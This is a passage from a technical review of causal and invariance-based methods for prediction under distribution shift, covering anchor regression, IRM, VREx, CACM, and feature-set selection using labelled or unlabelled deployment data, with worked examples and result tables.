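*Out-of-distribution robustness for multivariate analysis via causal regularisation* (Durand, Varando and colleagues, 2025) extends anchor regression to methods that predict several outcomes at once, as climate scientists often need to do. The penalty again applies to the part of the loss associated with the anchor. The paper shows that the worst-case guarantee carries over to any method whose loss is linear in the covariance matrix of the features and outcomes. Multi-output regression, reduced-rank regression and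 partial least squares meet this condition, but canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated combinations of features and outcomes, does not, because a correlation is not linear in the covariances.

In simulations with γ = 5, the compatible methods kept their R² fairly stable under shifts of limited strength, while canonical correlation analysis was less robust. Durand and colleagues also report that the approach works on real climate data. They stress that the guarantee assumes a linear system and that the approach is meant for stable prediction, not for recovering causal effects.

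*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) illustrates the second point with two features whose causal coefficients are 1 and 0. When the anchor only indicates which domain a case comes from, even an unlimited γ imposes only one restriction on the two coefficients. Many pairs satisfy it, so anchor regression does not converge to the causal pair. A related penalty gets closer to the causal pair in this example. Anchor regression can still be optimal for shifts like those between the training domains, but its coefficients are not reliable effect estimates.

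*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) adapts the penalty to boosted trees, a nonlinear model, to predict patient outcomes in hospitals outside the training data.

### Penalties that compare training domains

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (REx) also require data from several domains, but they aim to find a predictor that works in the same way in all of them. IRM looks for a representation of the features, φ(X), given which the average outcome is the same in every domain. VREx, the common form of REx, adds up the average losses in the training domains and penalises the variance between them:

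$$\sum_e R_e + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m)$$

Here *R*_e is the loss in domain *e*, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Neither method needs a causal graph, but both assume that the relationships that differ between training domains are the ones likely to change at deployment.

In the earlier example of the toxin X1, the illness Y and the laboratory reading X2, suppose the reading equals Y plus noise in one hospital and half of Y plus noise in another. The best predictor is 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 in the first hospital and 0.8 X1 + 0.4 X2 in the second. If only X1 is used, the best predictor is X1 itself in both hospitals, so IRM should discard the reading.

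If the hospitals use the same instrument, however, the best predictor using both features is the same at each. Neither penalty then discourages use of the reading, so both methods fail when a new hospital uses a different instrument, even with more training patients from the same two hospitals.

VREx can also fail when the amount of noise in Y differs between hospitals. Suppose the instrument is the same, but the noise in Y has variance 1 in one hospital and 2 in the other. A model with X1 alone has losses of 1 and 2, and VREx penalises the difference. A model that predicts Y = X2 has a loss of 1 in both hospitals. A strong enough VREx penalty therefore leads to a model that relies entirely on the reading, the feature that a new instrument would disrupt. IRM would still select X1, because the average outcome given X1 is the same in both hospitals.

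Neither method can succeed when no usable set of features keeps the same relationship to the outcome across environments, for example because states apply different eligibility rules. This may help explain why IRM and REx never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal features in the tabular tasks.

### Matching the penalty to the causal graph

IRM and REx apply the same kind of constraint to every dataset. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no fixed constraint of this type is right for every kind of shift. They consider attributes that alter an image without causing its label, such as lighting or rotation. The features that do cause the label are hidden in the pixels. Which independence condition these causal features meet depends on how the attribute is related to the label:

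| Relationship between attribute and label | Condition that the causal features meet |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | Independent of the attribute, with or without conditioning on the label |
| The label affects the attribute | Independent of the attribute among cases with the same label |
| A hidden variable affects both | Independent of the attribute, but only without conditioning on the label |
| Both affect which cases enter the data | Independent of the attribute among cases with the same label |

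The second and third rows conflict because a penalty that suits one case pushes the model away from the causal features in the other. When the label affects the attribute, the causal features are associated with the attribute through the label, and conditioning on the label removes this association. When a hidden variable affects both the label and the attribute, the label is a collider between the causal features and the hidden variable, so conditioning on the label creates an association between the causal features and the attribute.

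Kaur and colleagues' own method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), starts from the graph. The user states how each recorded attribute is related to the label, and CACM uses this to derive the conditions and penalises violations. If lighting depends on the label, for example, CACM penalises differences between the network's outputs under different lighting, comparing only images with the same label from the same domain. The user does not need to know the full graph, but does need outside knowledge of the type of relationship, because the data usually cannot reveal it.

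The table gives percentage accuracy in an unseen domain. The digits come from a two-class version of ColoredMNIST, where guessing scores 50% and the best possible score without using colour is 75%. The toys come from small NORB, a set of photographs in which the category is linked to the lighting.

| Method | Digits, colour link changes | Digits, rotation changes | Toys, lighting link changes |
|---|---|---|---|
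| Ordinary training | 30.9 | 61.9 | 65.5 |
| IRM | 50.0 | 61.2 | 66.7 |
| VREx | 30.3 | 62.1 | 64.7 |
| CACM | 70.4 | 62.4 | 85.4 |

Researchers had originally tested IRM and VREx on coloured digits, but here IRM did no better than guessing, and VREx did no better than ordinary training. CACM's advantage was large when the label affected the attribute and negligible when the two were unrelated. Part of the advantage comes from the extra information CACM was given about which attribute was misleading and how it was related to the label.

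Kaur and colleagues applied wrong constraints to the lighting of the toys to separate the value of the right constraint from the value of this information. The correct constraint, which conditioned on both the label and the domain, reached 85.4%. Three constraints that did not condition on both reached 72.7%, 76.2% and 79.7%. The best of these three conditioned only on the label, which is wrong here because the domains contain different toys. All three still beat ordinary training, so even a wrong constraint on the right attribute helped when the penalty strength was well chosen.

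When Kaur and colleagues strengthened the penalty, however, accuracy under a wrong constraint fell below 40%, while accuracy under the correct constraint did not drop in the same way. They had chosen the strength for their main results using validation images from the same distribution as the test domain. Without such data, an analyst with a wrong graph could easily choose a strength that makes predictions much worse than ordinary training would.

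## Choosing between feature sets with data from deployment

Most of the methods so far fix a model before any data arrive from the place where people will use it, but in practice some data are often available. A hospital that adopts a model has its own patients' measurements from the first day, and within weeks it may know the outcomes for a few dozen of them. The analyst then needs only a feature set that suits the shift that has occurred, rather than one that withstands every possible shift, as in the worst-case guarantee.

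How much the new data help depends on whether they include outcomes. Cases with a known outcome are labelled, and cases with features only are unlabelled. Source data are the training data from elsewhere, and target data are the data from deployment.

### Several candidates from partial knowledge

Partial causal knowledge seldom singles out one feature set. In the linear version of the skin cancer example from Kostin and colleagues, the outcome is the sum of two causes plus noise, and each of two symptoms is the outcome plus noise. The causes and noise terms all have variance 1. At deployment, the averages of both causes rise by *t*, and the first symptom rises by a further *t* because of the difference in skin tone. The second symptom keeps its relationship to the outcome. Models trained on the source population then have these mean squared errors:

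| Features in the model | Error at deployment |
|---|---|
| First cause only | 2 + *t*² |
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 + *t*²/9 |

The model with all four features predicts best while *t* is below about 1.2. Beyond that, the causes with the stable symptom are the best set. Which sets an analyst should consider depends on what the analyst knows:

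| Knowledge | Candidate sets |
|---|---|
| The graph, and which symptom shifts | Causes with the stable symptom; all features |
| The graph, and that the first symptom shifts, but not whether the second does | Causes; causes with the second symptom; all features |
| No graph, but data from two source populations that differ only in the first cause | The eight sets that contain the first cause |
| Nothing | All 16 sets |

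The full set is always a candidate because the shift may be small. In the third row, tests of invariance cannot rule out any of the eight sets, since only the first cause differs between the source populations. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the features common to all eight, which leaves just the first cause. A model that uses only that feature has the highest error in the example at every *t*. Keeping all eight sets as candidates is safer, as long as the analyst can find out later which predicts well.

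### Selecting with a few labelled examples

Kostin and colleagues' procedure uses a small labelled sample from deployment to make this choice:

1. Train a linear model on the source data for each candidate set.
2. Fit an ordinary regression to half of the target sample. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from this regression's by more than estimation error would explain. If no candidate is left, use a regression on target data instead.
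3. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average that favours those with low error. Discard candidates whose predictions are far from the average's, and repeat until no more drop out.

The second step guards against negative transfer, which means predicting worse with the source data than one would with the target data alone.

Let *M* be the number of candidates that survive the second step, *n* the number of labelled target examples, and Δ the margin, meaning the extra error of another candidate compared with the best one. Kostin and colleagues prove that the procedure matches the best candidate if every margin satisfies, up to a constant factor,

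$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log M}{n}$$

This requires plenty of source data, a best candidate close to the best possible linear model for the target domain, and a target sample whose minimum size grows with the number of features. Even when the margins are too small, the procedure's excess error is at most of order *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of features. A regression on the target data alone would achieve the same order of error.

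Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target sample can require a much larger margin, of order √(log *M*/*n*). The table compares these quantities for 16 candidates, 20 features and a noise variance of 1. It omits all constants, which could change the numbers several-fold.

| Labelled examples | Margin needed by the procedure | Margin needed by simple selection | Excess error of a regression on target data alone |
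|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.055 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Suppose the best candidate has almost no excess error and the others are worse by at least 0.05. With 100 labelled examples, the procedure should match the best candidate, while a regression fitted to the same examples would have an excess error of about 0.2. If the other candidates are worse by only 0.01, finding the best one would take about 280 examples.

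With two candidates, no algorithm can manage with fewer examples from deployment, even with unlimited source data. If *n* is below a constant divided by Δ, any method has a fixed chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8 in some problems, and a method that must pick one of the two candidates has a fixed chance of picking the worse one. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the factor log *M* is necessary with more than two candidates.

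This limit is less serious when the margin is small, because the wrong choice then predicts only slightly worse than the right one. With a margin of 0.01, either of two good candidates would still predict far better than a regression on 100 target examples. The choice matters most after a large shift, when it is also easiest to make. In the skin cancer example, the margin between the full model and the best invariant set grows with *t*².

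### Tests of the procedure

Kostin and colleagues simulated this example with 1,000 source cases and either four or eight labelled target examples. After small shifts, the procedure chose the full model. After large shifts, it chose the causes with the stable symptom, even when it started from all 16 sets. Causal knowledge mattered when shifts were moderate. With four labelled examples, the error then rose above that of the best invariant set, and it tended to rise more when there were more candidates. Using eight examples reduced this excess error considerably.

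They also ran three experiments on real data:

| Data | Source domains | Candidates | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings from a light tunnel | 3, with 10,000 cases each | Every feature set that passed tests of invariance | 6,000 held-out cases, 50 runs |
| Photographs from inside the tunnel | 3 | 21 models, from three training objectives and seven combinations of domains | 6,000 held-out cases, 5 runs |
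| Activity of ten genes in human cells | 4 | All 512 subsets of nine genes, used to predict the tenth | 5 to 60 labelled examples, 62 held-out cases, 20 runs |

On the sensor readings, the model trained on all source data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had low error with few labelled examples, and it outperformed simple selection as the sample grew. On the photographs, simple selection suffered from negative transfer, but the new procedure did not. Kostin and colleagues show the sizes of these differences only in charts.

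These experiments show that a few labels can be very useful, but they provide less evidence about the value of causal knowledge. In the gene data, tests of invariance rejected every feature set, so the candidates were all possible subsets. Comparing causally chosen candidates with an arbitrary collection of feature sets of the same size would separate the value of causal knowledge from that of the labels. The sensor and gene experiments also used target domains with strong shifts, where the theory predicts large margins, and Kostin and colleagues set the procedure's two constants by a rule of thumb that their proof does not cover.

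With enough labelled target data, the source data stop being useful. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* measures when this happens, using nine databases with about 400,000 patients. With very few local patients, a model trained on the other databases and left unchanged predicted best. With more local patients, refitting that model to them was better, and with enough of them, a model trained only on local patients was best.

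For five of the six main databases, the outside data were about as useful as data from 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they added nothing once data from 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For a children's hospital in China, they were only as useful as data from about 100 local patients for predicting lactate or creatinine, two blood measurements. A hospital that differs this much from the source hospitals may do better to collect its own data than to search for a stable set of features in the source hospitals' data.

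### Choosing from the features alone

Outcomes can take months or years to arrive, whereas features are available immediately. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* proposes a method, EACS, that uses unlabelled target data to decide when to trust features that are not causes. It needs labelled data from many training environments, such as days, hospitals or states:

1. Fit one model for each candidate feature set on the pooled training data.
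2. In each training environment, record every model's error and compute a summary of the features, such as their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Learn a rule, such as a small decision tree, that uses the summary to choose the model with the lowest expected error.
4. At deployment, compute the same summary from the unlabelled cases and apply the rule.

The main simulation uses the earlier example with a recorded cause, an unrecorded cause and a proxy. The environments differ in the average of the unrecorded cause, the variability of the recorded cause, or the noise in the proxy. Noise that makes the proxy harmful also increases the proxy's variance and weakens its correlation with the recorded cause, so the noise can show up in the summary. The table gives mean squared errors over 60 test environments and 1,000 replications. Unless a row is marked otherwise, there are 20 training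 environments of 100 cases for each type of shift, and the outcome noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Training data | EACS | Recorded cause only | Cause and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Shifts at most half as large as at deployment | 2.10 | 3.49 | 2.33 |
| No shifts | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
| 5 environments per type, noise of 10 | 2.80 | 3.52 | 2.49 |
| 5 cases per environment, noise of 10 | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.34 |

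EACS predicted about 8% better than always keeping the proxy in the standard setting. It did worse when the training data were scarce and noisy, and it could not learn when to drop the proxy if no training environment had disrupted it. The model with only the recorded cause had the highest error in every row.

A more flexible alternative lets every coefficient vary with the summary, instead of only switching features on and off. It had a lower error than EACS in the standard setting (1.81), but a higher error when eight irrelevant features were added (3.02 against 2.15) or when the training environments contained no shifts (3.45 against 2.42).

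The results on real data were modest. In the bicycle rental data, each of 730 days served as an environment. The mean squared error was 33.78 for EACS, 35.08 for least squares on all four weather variables and 30.37 for the flexible alternative. Invariant causal prediction accepted no feature set, so it predicted a constant and had an error of 47.44. In census income data from 51 US states and territories, the errors were 0.6140 for EACS, 0.6165 for least squares and 0.6134 for the flexible alternative. These differences are small compared with the variation between groups of states.

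The true causes are unknown in both datasets, and all four weather variables in the bicycle data could plausibly affect rentals. For that dataset, tuning also selected a version of EACS that averaged the models for different feature sets instead of choosing one. The results are therefore better evidence for adapting a model to local conditions than for any particular rule about causal features.

### Requiring a known cause

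Causal knowledge can also limit which feature sets such a method can choose. In another simulation in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, also with 1,000 replications, every candidate set had to include the recorded cause, which reduced the candidates from four to two. This constraint lowered the error when the outcome was noisy and there were few training environments or few cases in each. Otherwise, the constrained and unconstrained versions performed similarly.

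The constraint probably helped when data were scarce and noisy because an unconstrained method can then drop a real cause by accident, whereas with better data it learns to keep the cause anyway. The constraint did not make up for an uninformative summary or for training environments without strong shifts, because neither problem involves the recorded cause.

Even a correct constraint can make predictions worse. If the required cause is correlated with an unrecorded one, its coefficient partly reflects the unrecorded cause's effect. When that correlation changes, dropping the required cause might improve the predictions, but the constrained model has to keep it.

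### What unlabelled data cannot show

Unlabelled data are enough to measure a collinearity shift, because the measure uses only the correlations between features, and they can also help to explain the shift. In the earlier toxin example, three changes each lowered the correlation between the toxin and the laboratory reading to 0.40, but the reading was worth dropping only when it had become noisier. The reading's variance is 3 in training, and it becomes 2.38 if exposure to the toxin varies less, 1.48 if the reading responds less to the illness, and 6.25 if the reading becomes noisier. An analyst who knew that one of these three changes had occurred could therefore use the variance to identify which one, without any outcomes.

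But the analyst has to know which changes are possible. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* describes two changes that no unlabelled data can tell apart. In one, the unrecorded cause becomes more variable. In the other, the proxy becomes noisier by the same amount. With an added variance of 6 and models trained without shifts, the errors are:

| Change at deployment | Recorded cause only | Cause and proxy |
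|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Unrecorded cause more variable | 8 | 3 |
| Proxy noisier | 2 | 3 |

Both changes raise the proxy's variance from 3 to 9 and weaken its correlation with the recorded cause from −0.58 to −0.33. When all variables are normally distributed, the recorded features have the same joint distribution in both cases, but the analyst should keep the proxy in one case and drop it in the other. In simulations of such pairs, EACS chose each feature set as often under one change as under the other, so its error lay between those of the two fixed models.

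The relationship between the features and the outcome can also change while the features stay the same, as when similar households live under different food stamp rules, and this change cannot be detected from unlabelled data.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this limit. Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at deployment only if assumptions about the shift determine the outcome's distribution given the features. So no method of estimating accuracy can work for every kind of shift.

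One such assumption is that some feature set supports the same classification rule in both domains. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that unlabelled target data can then rule out some feature sets. Suppose two features each separate the classes perfectly in the source data. If the target cases have familiar values on one feature but unfamiliar values on the other, the analyst can rule out the second feature. If both features have familiar values but imply different classes for the same cases, the analyst needs labels to choose between them. Few labels may be enough. For choosing a fixed number of features, the sample size that the paper proves sufficient grows roughly with the logarithm of the number available.

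In the proxy example, about 50 labelled cases would usually be enough to identify the better model. It would have the lower average squared error on those cases about 95% of the time if the proxy had become noisier, and almost always if the unrecorded cause had become more variable.
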